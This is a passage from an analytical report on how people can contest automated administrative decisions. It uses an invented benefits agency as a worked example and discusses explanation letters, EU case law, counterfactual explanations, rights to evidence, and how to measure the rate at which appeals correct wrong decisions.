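The invented agency's letter to Helen Marsh contains two sentences: "We have suspended your payment after a change in your income. A member of staff checked this decision." Both are true, but Marsh can't check either. She doesn't know which income the agency means, which month it looked at or what the limit is.

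Suppose the limit is €1,000 a month. In March, her former employer paid her €1,600 in wages, half of which she had earned in October and half in November. She had no other income in those three months. Under the agency's policy, wages count in the month the claimant earned them, so she never exceeded the limit. The table sets out a better letter, sentence by sentence.

| Sentence in the new letter | What it allows Marsh to do |
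|---|---|
| "We have suspended your payment because our records show income of €1,600 in March, and the monthly limit is €1,000." | Compare the sum, the month and the limit with her own records |
| "The €1,600 comes from a payroll report by your former employer, Alder Print." | Recognise the back pay, or notice if the agency has used someone else's record |
| "Our computer system counted all of it as March income because you received it in March." | See which rule the system applied |
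| "Under our policy, wages count in the months when you earned them." | Notice that the system's rule differs from the policy |
| "The system has no information about when you earned the money." | Realise that she knows something the agency does not |
| "A caseworker compared the payroll report with the limit but did not contact you or see a payslip." | Know what the human check covered, and that her payslip would be new evidence |
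| "If you earned any of this money in other months, send us a payslip or a letter from the employer that shows the dates." | Choose evidence that would settle the point |

The letter also needs a deadline and the contact details of someone who can restore the payment, as the test of voice requires.

The agency already has nearly all the information in this letter, and it could reuse the sentences about its policy and the missing dates whenever it suspends payments because of wages. Its managers may still dislike those sentences, because readers will wonder why the agency stops payments before finding out when people earned the money. The agency would do better to ask claimants first. Until it does, leaving the sentences out would only hide the problem from the people best placed to report it.

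Daniel Reid, the claimant who reported his hours late because his father was dying, needs different information. His letter should say that the policy excuses lateness for good reason, give a few examples, and state that the agency has no reason on file. Without this information, he may not realise that his father's illness is relevant.

### What the Court of Justice requires

The leading European ruling on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she sought an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, this information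 suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK needed much more: her data, the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. To let CK check this, the expert wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

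The Court of Justice did not adopt that list. It held that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the company from meeting it. The Court reasoned that the right is meant to let people express their point of view and contest a decision, which they cannot properly do if they do not understand the reasons for it. It also held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the result it gave CK and the one it gave the operator.

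An assessor can test whether a letter gives the reasons "actually applied" by running the system again on a test claim in which the fact cited in the letter has been changed. If the invented agency's letter gives income as the reason for suspension, but the system still recommends suspension when income is set to zero, something else contributed to the result. The letter may still be true, since a claimant could be over both an income limit and a savings limit. But it is incomplete, and a claimant who disproved the income figure would be surprised to lose again.

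Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it did not have to tell CK more because of a trade secret, but the Court rejected a general exemption for trade secrets. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the affected person may see. The Court also held that EU law does not allow Austrian law to exclude access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

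This is a sensible compromise, because a judge can check a formula that a competitor would like to copy. But the affected person may then have to rely on someone who doesn't know her circumstances to find the error. The process can also take years. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK either meaningful information or a proper reason for withholding it, and she was still trying to enforce that judgment when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025.

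The ruling concerns decisions made solely by automated means, so it may not cover a deployer whose human reviewers play a meaningful part in its decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act could entitle some of the people affected by those decisions to an explanation, although its start date is disputed.

### General and specific explanations in the Dutch draft

In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines on how organisations should meet these duties and invited comments until 26 May. The draft is separate from the authority's guidance on human intervention. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), it applies to decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

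The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidelines distinguish two kinds of explanation, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). A general explanation describes the process for everyone, including the categories of data the organisation may use and how much weight the factors carry overall. The organisation should offer it without being asked, usually before the decision. A specific explanation covers one person's case: the data that affected the decision, how much weight they carried, the steps the algorithm took, any intermediate scores and how the data led to the result. The organisation should provide this on request.

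Marsh needs the specific explanation, because the general one would tell her only that the agency considers wages. If the specific explanation is available only on request, she must first suspect an error, which her original letter gives her no reason to do, and then receive the answer before her time to appeal runs out. Article 12 of the GDPR gives an organisation a month to answer a request for access to data, and longer in complex cases, while an appeal deadline may be two weeks. An assessor should compare the two periods. If the explanation can arrive after the deadline, the agency should either put it in the first letter or start the appeal period when the claimant receives it.

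The draft also recommends layered explanations, with a short overview first and more detail for those who want it. This would suit the invented agency, as long as the overview included the €1,600 and the month. Hogan Lovells report that the regulator advises against words such as "may", "could" and "possibly", citing an Amsterdam court that found them unclear. A sentence such as "Your income may have affected this decision" gives the reader nothing to dispute. An organisation that limits an explanation to protect a trade secret, or to stop people gaming the system, must show a concrete risk and tell the person that it has left something out and why.

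For complex models, the draft discusses explanations that show the weight of each factor or what would have changed the result, but the regulator warns that organisations may have to add further information. Explaining a large language model's recommendation is especially difficult because the reasons the model gives may not reflect how it reached that recommendation. If an agency has no other way to find out, it will struggle to explain the procedure "actually applied", and under the Court's ruling it cannot use complexity as an excuse. An assessor should ask what evidence the agency has, apart from the model's own account, that the stated reasons affected the result.

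### What a counterfactual explanation leaves out

A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have changed the decision, such as "had your income been €5,000 higher, we would have approved the loan". Deployers like these explanations because they are easy to generate automatically, don't reveal how the model works, and make sense to almost anyone. The Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a national court could find it sufficient to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

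Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that counterfactual explanations are much better at helping people reapply than at helping them contest a past decision. Reapplying, which computer scientists call "recourse", leaves the original decision in place. The person accepts that decision and wants to know what to change about herself. Someone who contests a decision thinks the decision-maker has made a mistake and needs enough evidence of one to trigger a review.

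The invented agency could tell Marsh, "Had your March income been €1,000 or less, we would have continued your payment." This is true, and it would help her next month, when she will have no income to report. But it suggests that the agency was right about March. She did receive €1,600, so she may conclude that she has no case.

Another counterfactual is equally true: "Had your employer paid you €800 in October and €800 in November, we would have continued your payment." This one shows Marsh that the date of payment decided her case, and she would probably ask why it should matter when her employer paid. Many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, and they are useful for different purposes, a difficulty Huang and Grote call the "Rashomon problem". Programs usually look for the smallest change that reverses the result, and one that measured change by the sums involved might well choose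 the first counterfactual.

The choice matters even more if a person suspects discrimination. Advice on reapplying should mention only things she can change, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns things she can't, such as her race or age. Huang and Grote point out that an employer's model might still reject a candidate if she were white, or if she were a man, yet accept her if she were a white man. Checking each characteristic separately would miss this. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,023 combinations to check, too many to list in a letter. A company that chooses which counterfactual to send also has a reason to avoid the damaging ones.

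Counterfactuals can sometimes reveal that a decision relied on a wrong fact. In an example from the paper, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debts are too high compared with her income. If the bank tells her what debt-to-income ratio would have been low enough, and she finds hers is already lower, she knows the bank's figures are wrong. But the bank might have sent her a counterfactual about something else. Huang and Grote's simpler remedy is to show Aisha the bank's record and ask her whether it is correct.

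Circumstances that the model ignored are harder to find. In one hypothetical example, a hospital model predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun, a vegan, but would not if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue, so the prediction looks reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassemia, so the danger for him is too much iron. The counterfactual would help him only if he knew enough medicine to see why the usual pattern does not fit him.

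Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a caseworker who knows which ones are worth asking. They accept that caseworkers cost money and that the number of questions would need a limit, because unrestricted access could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. Their examples are invented, so they show how counterfactuals can fail but not how often. One well-chosen example is still enough for an assessor to reject the assumption that a true and comprehensible counterfactual must be a good explanation.

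### Scores that people cannot check

A person may understand the reason for a decision and still be unable to check whether it is true. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas considered scores that a school district used to judge its teachers. A private company calculated the scores from pupils' test results using secret software. A low score meant that a teacher's pupils had made less progress than the software predicted. That was easy to understand, but no teacher could recalculate her score. Because the scores depended on one another, even complete records of her own pupils would not have let her do so.

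The judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, and allowed their due process claim to go to trial. The district settled before trial, so no court finally decided whether it had violated their rights. The ruling is still useful to an assessor because the teachers did not have to prove that particular scores were wrong, which they could hardly have done when the secrecy they complained about kept the evidence from them.

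The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has criticised an online assessment that gives employers more detailed results than it gives job applicants. Applicants who don't know what the employer saw can hardly argue against it.

An assessor should therefore ask, for each reason in a letter, what the affected person would need in order to check it. For Marsh, a copy of the payroll report and the policy on back pay would be enough. A Houston teacher would have needed other people's data and access to the software, or an independent expert with both. If the deployer will not provide this to the affected person or anyone acting for her, the reason fails the test, even if the letter states it clearly.

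### The proposal for rights to evidence

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that lawmakers have focused too much on explanations and should give people rights to evidence. Stewart's example is a loan applicant who learns that she was refused because her credit history is too short and her debt too high. She understands the reasons but can't verify the figures, test whether different ones would have changed the result, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

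Stewart's main proposal is a right to "counterfactual interrogation". An affected person could change the system's inputs, see whether the result changed and use what she found in an appeal, without having to sue first. The deployer would not have to reveal how the system works. In high-risk fields, a licensed representative would query the system for her. This resembles Huang and Grote's suggestion, but Stewart would make it a legal right.

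Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal disputes over algorithms in 19 countries between 2012 and 2025. People with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases that had ended, while those with no access succeeded in 1 of 11.

The difference is striking, but it does not show that access to evidence wins cases. Stewart acknowledges that people with strong cases and good lawyers may be more likely to obtain evidence. The difference is also hard to interpret because, in borderline cases, Stewart counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so a well-founded complaint could put a case in the group with access. One researcher classified all the cases, and 17 of the 28 without access were still undecided. A settlement counted as a success only if it was worth at least $50,000, so few of these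 disputes can have resembled an ordinary benefits appeal.

In six cases about online platforms, the claimants had full access to evidence about the algorithm and still lost, because American law protects platforms from liability for much of what their users post. Evidence is of little use if the law does not recognise the complaint or if nobody is required to hear it.

The argument from fairness does not depend on these figures. If a deployer can test its system and the affected person can't, the deployer controls the evidence in a dispute about its own mistakes. At the invented agency, Marsh could enter two €800 payments, dated October and November, and see that the system would have let her payment continue. That would prove the payment date decided her case. She would still need the agency's policy to show that the date should not have decided it, because testing the system reveals only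 the rule it applies. Reid would learn nothing from the same tool if the system had no field for a dying parent.

An agency might object that people would use such a tool to learn how to cheat. This objection is weak when the rule is a published income limit, but stronger when the system looks for signs of fraud. In that case, the agency could let the appeal reviewer or an independent adviser run the tests for the claimant.

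### When a person decides with a score

If an official uses a system's output to reach her own decision, the affected person needs to know how the system produced the output and what the official did with it. Huang and Grote, who otherwise discuss only fully automated decisions, observe that an official can misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one. A letter explaining the decision therefore needs to cover both the official's judgement and the system's output, which may have persuaded her.

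Suppose the invented agency also scores claimants on how likely they are to report their hours late again. The reviewer sees Reid's high score and refuses to excuse him. She writes to him that his father's illness does not explain a full week's delay. Reid asks the hospital for a letter showing that he was there every day that week. If the score decided the matter, he is gathering evidence against a reason that made little difference.

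A reviewer may leave the score out of the written reasons without lying. People often do not know how much a recommendation influenced them, as the Commission's experiment with recruiters and lenders suggested, and someone who has to justify a decision tends to look for reasons that sound good. An assessor can test for this influence by preparing 100 test files in two versions that differ only in the score, and giving each version to a different reviewer. If reviewers refuse 60 of the high-score versions and 40 of the low-score versions, the score probably changed the result in about 20 cases. If hardly any of their written reasons mention the score, the reviewers are leaving one of the real grounds out of their letters.

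Reasons written after a complaint need particular care because they may not describe how the decision was made. When Marsh asks why the agency stopped her payment, a staff member who had no part in the decision may read the file and write a thoughtful page about her employment history, even though the first reviewer only compared two numbers. If the agency sends that page as the explanation for the decision, Marsh will believe someone weighed her history, and she may argue about that instead of the numbers. Agencies that use a language model to draft such letters run the same risk on a larger scale, because the model can produce a plausible reason for almost any file.

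The remedy is to have the first reviewer record her reason when she decides, even in one line, and to keep it with the system's output and a list of the documents she opened. The assessor can then compare the later letter with that record. If the letter relies on a document that nobody had opened before the decision, that document was not a ground for it.

An agency may still change its reasons for a decision. An appeal reviewer, for example, can properly uphold a suspension on a better ground than the original one. But she should say that this is a new decision and give the claimant a chance to answer the new ground.

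### Experiments on reasons and explanation styles

Researchers have more often tested whether explanations make decisions seem fair than whether they help people challenge them. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compared four styles of explanation for automated decisions about, for example, loans and car insurance. The first listed how strongly each factor had counted. The second was a counterfactual, which described what would have had to be different for the decision to change. The third described a similar past customer, and the fourth gave the success rates of people with the same characteristics, such as age or sex.

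The researchers interviewed 19 people in a laboratory and then ran two online experiments. In the first, each of 325 participants saw a series of cases with only one style of explanation, or none. With a few exceptions, the style made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. In the second, 65 participants saw all four styles applied to the same person, and the differences were clearer. They tended to judge a decision less favourably when the explanation described a similar customer, especially compared with the counterfactual explanation.

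Most people receive one letter about one decision, so the first experiment is closer to their situation. An agency that asked a focus group to compare four draft letters would be repeating the second experiment, and might find a strong preference that disappears when each person receives only the preferred letter.

The interviews also suggest why counterfactual explanations are popular. One participant approved of a loan refusal because the explanation showed what the applicant could have done differently, such as borrowing less. That response is reasonable if the bank's figures are right, but if they are wrong, the same explanation could lead the applicant to accept a mistake and blame herself for it.

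*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), a study from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, tested how reasons in official letters affect perceived fairness. The 4,250 participants in Germany, matched to the population by age, gender and education, each read about an asylum seeker wanting to move to another reception centre, a mother applying for a daycare place and a student applying for a master's course. The letters either had a human signature or stated that the decision was fully automated, and they gave one of four kinds of reasons or none. Participants rated fairness from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the rating compared with a letter that gave none.

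| Reasons in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| The authority followed the "applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The criteria, and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| The criteria, and why this application failed | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Reasons specific to the application raised the ratings most, and they helped automated decisions more than human ones. When the letter gave no reasons, participants rated automated decisions more than 0.47 points lower than human ones. When it explained why the particular application had failed, the gap shrank to 0.17. This is good evidence that people notice whether a letter addresses the specific case, and a good reason to write letters that do.

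The first row of the table is more troubling because a statement that the authority followed the applicable regulations raised fairness ratings for both kinds of decision, even though it gives the reader nothing to check. For university admissions decided by a human, Henning and Langenbach found no significant difference in ratings between this statement and the individual reasons. An agency that relied on fairness ratings could therefore conclude that this statement is an adequate explanation.

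Even the best-rated letter might not help someone challenge the decision. It told the mother that the daycare centres she had chosen had no free places. She could understand that, but she had no way to check whether it was true, or whether a family who applied after her had received a place.

Neither study asked participants to find a mistake, but an assessor can test this quite cheaply. Suppose the invented agency recruits 60 people who have claimed benefits before. Each receives a short description of a claimant's circumstances, a payslip, a bank statement and a letter suspending the claimant's payment. In two-thirds of the cases the agency has made an error: a wrong sum, a misapplied rule or an overlooked circumstance. Half the participants get the old two-sentence letter and half get the new one. The assessor asks each participant whether the decision is right and, if not, what they would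 send to prove it wrong.

The participants whose letters describe correct decisions show whether the new wording leads people to see errors that do not exist. The assessor should also report each type of error separately, because a letter that helps nearly everyone spot a wrong sum may still leave most readers, including Marsh, unaware that the agency has put the right sum in the wrong month.

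## Measuring whether wrong decisions are corrected

Suppose the invented agency sends Helen Marsh the improved letter, and she posts her payslip in April. It reaches an appeal reviewer who has no stake in the result, does not defer to the system and has written authority to restore the payment. The reviewer agrees that Marsh earned the wages in October and November, and says so in a clear and accurate reply. On paper, this procedure passes the tests of voice, neutrality and explanation. But the reply arrives on 20 July, after Marsh lost her flat in June. In August, the system rechecks the spring payroll records, finds €1,600 in March and recommends another suspension.

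### What a remedy needs

To give Marsh recourse, the agency would need:

- an appeal reviewer with the power to replace the decision, not only to send it back
- a decision before the harm becomes irreversible
- a pause in the suspension while the appeal is open, where this is possible
- repayment of the money she missed
- a correction to the underlying data, so that the error does not recur.

A reviewer who can only send a case back leaves the decision to the team that made the mistake, and that team may run the same comparison again. Even a reviewer who can change the decision herself may depend on a payments office to carry it out. The assessor should therefore count the days between each successful appeal and the day the money arrives.

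How fast the agency has to act depends on the harm. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, lists missed rent and possible eviction, medication that people can no longer afford, and cuts to the home care that disabled people need to eat, dress and wash. Someone without medication may be able to wait a few days, and a tenant perhaps a month. An agency could decide every appeal within an eight-week target and still be too late for both.

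A pause removes much of this pressure. In Scotland, people who challenge a decision to cut or stop certain disability benefits can apply for Short-term Assistance, which makes up the lost income in the meantime. A pause that people must request helps only those who know about it, so an assessor should find out how many use it. The Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review Decision making for Adult Disability Payment* (2026) considers uptake for one of these benefits. The assessor should also check whether people who lose must repay the money. If Marsh had to pay back everything she received during a failed appeal, she might well decline it. Some decisions are hard to pause. For example, an employer cannot keep every job open while rejected applicants appeal.

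Repayment should cover the benefit for the missing months and, ideally, costs such as late fees on the rent. Abiri argues that remedies should fix both outcomes and rules. Marsh's record should show the months in which she earned the wages, and if the program's rule caused the error, other claimants need the correction too.

### Calculating the correction rate

A wrongly suspended claimant gets her payment back in time only if she passes four stages, so the correction rate is a product of four shares:

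Correction rate = usable notice × appeal × timely decision × correct reversal

Each share is calculated only from the people who passed the previous stage. At the hypothetical agency, team A overrides half of the system's wrong recommendations, which leaves 250 wrong suspensions a month.

| Stage | Share who pass it | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The agency wrongly suspends the payment | | 250 |
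| The person receives a notice she can use | 90% | 225 |
| She appeals | 12% | 27 |
| The appeal reviewer decides before the harm occurs | 90% | about 24 |
| The appeal reviewer correctly reverses the decision | 80% | about 19 |

The agency corrects about 19 of the 250 wrong suspensions, or 8%. If it published only the success rate of timely appeals, it would report 80%.

By the same calculation, the agency would correct more wrong decisions by persuading twice as many people to appeal than by perfecting its notices, its speed and its appeal reviewers. If 24% of people appealed instead of 12% and nothing else changed, it would correct about 39 cases in total, compared with 30 if it perfected the other three and the appeal rate stayed at 12%.

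The table is based on the simplifying assumption that only wrongly suspended people appeal. Team A also approves 9,450 correct suspensions. If 2% of those claimants appealed, there would be 189 more appeals, and about 170 would receive a decision in the same time. If all 170 rightly lost, the success rate of timely appeals would fall from 80% to 10%, but the agency would still correct the same 19 cases. A success rate can therefore change greatly without any change in recourse.

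The assessor can reuse evidence from the earlier tests to estimate the shares. Blind re-decision gives the number of wrong suspensions, and calls to a sample of those claimants show how many received a notice they could use. To judge whether corrections came in time, the assessor needs to know when the harm would have occurred, which the agency probably does not record. Asking claimants when their rent was due would be a reasonable start.

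To measure correct reversals, the assessor has to look at the appeals that failed. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) identifies three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker to reverse an algorithm's decision by its own standards. The person's data may contain a wrong value. The system may have neglected evidence that outweighs its prediction, such as Marsh's payslip. Or equally accurate models may disagree about the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. If an assessor finds such evidence in the files of people who lost, the appeal reviewers are missing cases they should reverse.

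### What published appeal figures show

Few organisations publish enough data to calculate a correction rate. Some of the most detailed figures concern Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older and disabled Americans receive their public health insurance. These plans often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF, found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those. The table compares these figures with those for one insurer and for traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly.

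| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded, at least partly | All denials overturned on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | about 9% |
| Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | under 1% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | about 2% |

The last column does not measure the share of wrong denials that were corrected, because nobody knows how many denials were wrong. The figures also do not separate requests that insurers reviewed with AI from the rest. KFF points out that a reversal may mean that the insurer should have approved the request at once, or that the doctor left out a document and sent it later. In either case, the patient may have waited for treatment.

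The British disability benefit Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a useful comparison because officials decide the claims, so its problems do not come from automation. A claimant who disagrees with a decision must ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider it before she can appeal to an independent tribunal. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* reports that 34% of completed reconsiderations of initial decisions led to an appeal. DWP conceded 19% of those appeals before the hearing, and tribunals overturned 3% of all initial decisions.

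That 3% is less reassuring than it may look because its denominator includes decisions that gave claimants everything they asked for. Claimants who do appeal often win. Benefits and Work's *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall*, an article by an advice service, reports a quarter in which claimants won 64% of PIP appeals. Of the appeals that followed reviews of existing awards, DWP conceded 45% before a hearing. This suggests it could have corrected many of those decisions at reconsideration, though some claimants may have sent new evidence afterwards.

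Reconsideration also takes time. The median wait was 79 days in January 2026, down from 87 the previous October, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*. Half of the claimants therefore waited at least 79 days before they could go to a tribunal. If the invented agency decided only 40% of appeals before the rent fell due, it would correct about nine wrong suspensions a month instead of 19.

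### What a high reversal rate means

People are more likely to appeal when they have good evidence, so the outcomes of appeals may be a poor guide to the quality of decisions that nobody appealed. When most appeals succeed, critics tend to conclude that the first decisions were poor, while managers tend to conclude that the appeals work well, and both may be right.

An assessor can separate these explanations by having caseworkers decide a random sample of unappealed cases again, without seeing the original decisions. At the invented agency, if only wrongly suspended people appeal, 223 of the 9,673 unappealed suspensions are wrong, and caseworkers would find about 23 errors in a sample of 1,000. An error rate of 2.3% next to a reversal rate of 80% would show that the people who appeal are a very unusual group. If the caseworkers instead found 600 errors, the problem would be the first decisions.

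The caseworkers can also decide a sample of appeals again, including ones that failed, to check how well appeals are judged. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the appeal reviewers are too strict or too lenient, or that the policy is unclear.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) carried out a review of this kind for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*. The office randomly sampled 250 prior-authorisation denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them. They found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

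In the same year, insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials that people appealed. That rate is far higher than the 13% of denials that were wrong, which suggests that it depends heavily on which cases people appeal and what evidence they add. This does not excuse the wrong denials. According to HHS OIG, insurers had applied clinical criteria that Medicare's rules do not contain, asked for unnecessary documents, and made manual and system errors. Missing documents cannot explain every reversal, because insurers sometimes said that a request lacked documentation when the records already in the file were sufficient.

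These figures give a rough upper limit on the correction rate. People appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019, so insurers overturned about 6% of all denials. If every reversal had corrected a wrong denial, appeals would have corrected slightly under half of the wrong denials. The true share was probably lower, because some reversals must have depended on new documents. The comparison is imprecise, since the sample covers one week and only some insurers, but it is much more informative than the reversal rate alone.

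### Who does not appeal

Fierce Healthcare's *OIG dings Medicare Advantage plans for use of prior authorization* reports that when insurers in the sample reversed wrong denials, they typically did so because a patient or provider had disputed the denial or the insurer had found its own error. A patient may have a doctor's office that knows how to dispute a denial and wants to be paid, but Marsh has nobody with a similar interest in her case.

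Some people don't appeal because they never learned of the decision or didn't suspect a mistake. Others know that the agency is wrong but are ill, cannot take time off work or expect to lose. Lawfare warns that opaque appeal processes can overwhelm people who are already struggling to meet basic needs. A wrongful suspension can put someone in that position, so the people it harms most may be the least able to contest it.

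An average appeal rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that half of the 250 people whose payments team A wrongly stops have help from an advice centre. If 20% of the people with help appeal and 4% of those without help do, the overall rate is still 12%. But with the other shares unchanged, about 16 of the 19 people who get their payments back had help. The assessor should therefore calculate the correction rate separately for groups that may find it harder to appeal, such as people who need an interpreter or have no fixed address.

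Appeal rates vary between organisations, which suggests that they do not depend only on the people affected. Among Medicare Advantage insurers, the share of denials that people appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors may settle some disagreements informally, and CVS may have denied more requests that doctors thought were worth appealing. An assessor who finds a low appeal rate should look for explanations like these before concluding that people are satisfied.

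The invented agency could raise its rate by telephoning everyone whose payment it stops and recording any objection as an appeal. It could also pay advice centres to help. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could let the public examine large official records at much lower cost. Claimants without lawyers might use similar tools to prepare appeals. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. With such a right, an organisation of benefit claimants could challenge the treatment of back pay even if Marsh never wrote to the agency.

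### Huq's objection to human review

All these measures assume that more appeals mean fewer errors. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) considers four arguments for a general right to a human decision: that it would make decisions more accurate, that it would protect people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, that machine decisions are too impersonal or poorly reasoned, and that they harm society. Huq concludes that none of these arguments justifies such a right.

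Huq observes that American courts judge a procedure's accuracy by whether it keeps errors across many cases to an acceptable level, and do not promise each person a correct result. For tasks that both people and prediction tools can perform, he finds that the tools often make fewer errors overall. He would therefore give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" from a system that meets standards of accuracy, due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* explains that he sees more promise in improving machines than in replacing them with people. He would not use machines for moral judgements, or where there is nothing suitable for them to predict.

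Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* argues that appeals can increase the number of wrong decisions. It cites research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, which found that people who review the output of even simple statistical tools tend to add mistakes. It also warns that better-off people are more likely to appeal, whether or not they are right. When British and international exam authorities predicted pupils' grades during the pandemic, wealthy parents could have objected to low grades that their children deserved, and fallible reviewers might have raised them, which could have increased the total number of wrong grades. The essay therefore prefers compulsory audits or an ombudsman to individual lawsuits.

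The invented figures show when this could happen. Suppose the 189 people whose payments the agency rightly stopped do appeal, and reviewers decide 170 of these appeals in time. If reviewers wrongly restore payments in 10% of the 170 cases, they add 17 errors and correct 19, so appeals barely reduce total errors. If they wrongly restore payments in 15%, they add about 26 errors, and the total rises. An assessor can measure how often reviewers wrongly restore payments by including successful appeals in the re-decision sample.

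A wrongly restored payment, like a false override, usually does less harm than a wrongful suspension, so an agency could reasonably accept a few more mistakes in total. This reasoning would not work for exam grades, where an undeserved university place may displace another applicant.

Michigan's MiDAS system, which wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, gives the objection only mixed support. An essay in Psyche reports that about 85% of the system's 40,195 automated fraud findings between 2013 and 2015 were false, compared with about 44% when people worked with the system. The essay rightly calls the second rate little better than a coin toss, but it is about half the first. The cases that people handled may have been different, so the comparison does not prove that they prevented errors, but it gives little reason to think they added any.

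Huq's case for improving the system is more persuasive. If 150 of team A's 250 wrong suspensions involve back pay, an automatic query to employers could prevent all 150, nearly eight times as many as the agency corrects through appeals. The query would also help people who would never have appealed.

### Replies from scholars of contestation

Someone has to notice the problem before the agency can add that query. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run. Marsh's payslip would show the back-pay error, but auditors of the invented system would miss it unless they contacted claimants or obtained their payslips.

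Like much of Green's evidence, Meehl's research concerns prediction, so it applies less to an appeal reviewer who has a new document, such as Marsh's payslip. Huq treats the chance to add new evidence separately from his argument about overall accuracy, so that argument alone does not count against Marsh's appeal.

Other scholars doubt that good average results justify applying a rule to a person it does not fit. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes to judge such rules by how far they take account of the individual, how uncertain they are and how much harm they may do. By these standards, a system that stops someone's only income should use much more information about her than one that chooses which leaflet to send. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be expressed in numbers, which changes the nature of the decision.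 In Daniel Reid's case, for example, the agency should consider his father's illness when it judges his lateness. Solove and Matsumi accept, however, that people often review algorithms badly, so their argument supports human judgement more clearly than a human check on a score.

Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that American law should include an individual right to contest AI decisions as well as rules for the systems themselves. An audit cannot replace an appeal, because it could improve the invented system for next year's claimants but would not restore Marsh's payment this month.

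Kaminski and Urban also distinguish four models for such a right, based on two choices. A law can set precise rules in advance or state a general standard that someone interprets later, and it can focus on the procedure for a challenge or on what the person is entitled to. The table gives an example of each model for the invented agency.

| | Precise rule | General standard |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The agency must answer within ten days or resume the payment | The agency must give claimants a fair chance to respond |
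| Entitlement | Wages count in the months when the claimant earned them | The agency must excuse late reports when there is good reason |

The precise rules are more useful to Marsh. The ten-day limit would protect her rent, and the reviewer could decide her appeal by applying the rule on wages. An assessor could easily check whether the agency followed both rules. Reid needs the standard on good reasons, because no list written in advance is likely to cover every family emergency. But he would also benefit from the ten-day limit, since a decision that takes three months may come too late to help him.

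## What speed and volume do to individual review

A ten-day limit on appeals would protect Helen Marsh's rent only if the invented agency had enough appeal reviewers to meet it. First review depends on staffing too. The agency's four first reviewers together have 480 hours a month for 10,000 recommendations, or 2.9 minutes per recommendation. In that time a reviewer can compare a payroll record with the income limit, but she cannot telephone Marsh, wait for a payslip and read it.

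### How many cases the reviewers can handle

Suppose a proper review, including contact with the claimant, takes 30 minutes. The four reviewers could then complete 960 a month, less than a tenth of the total. Reviewing all 10,000 would take 5,000 hours, which would require 42 reviewers. An assessor should make this calculation early, because training cannot help reviewers who have only three minutes for a 30-minute review.

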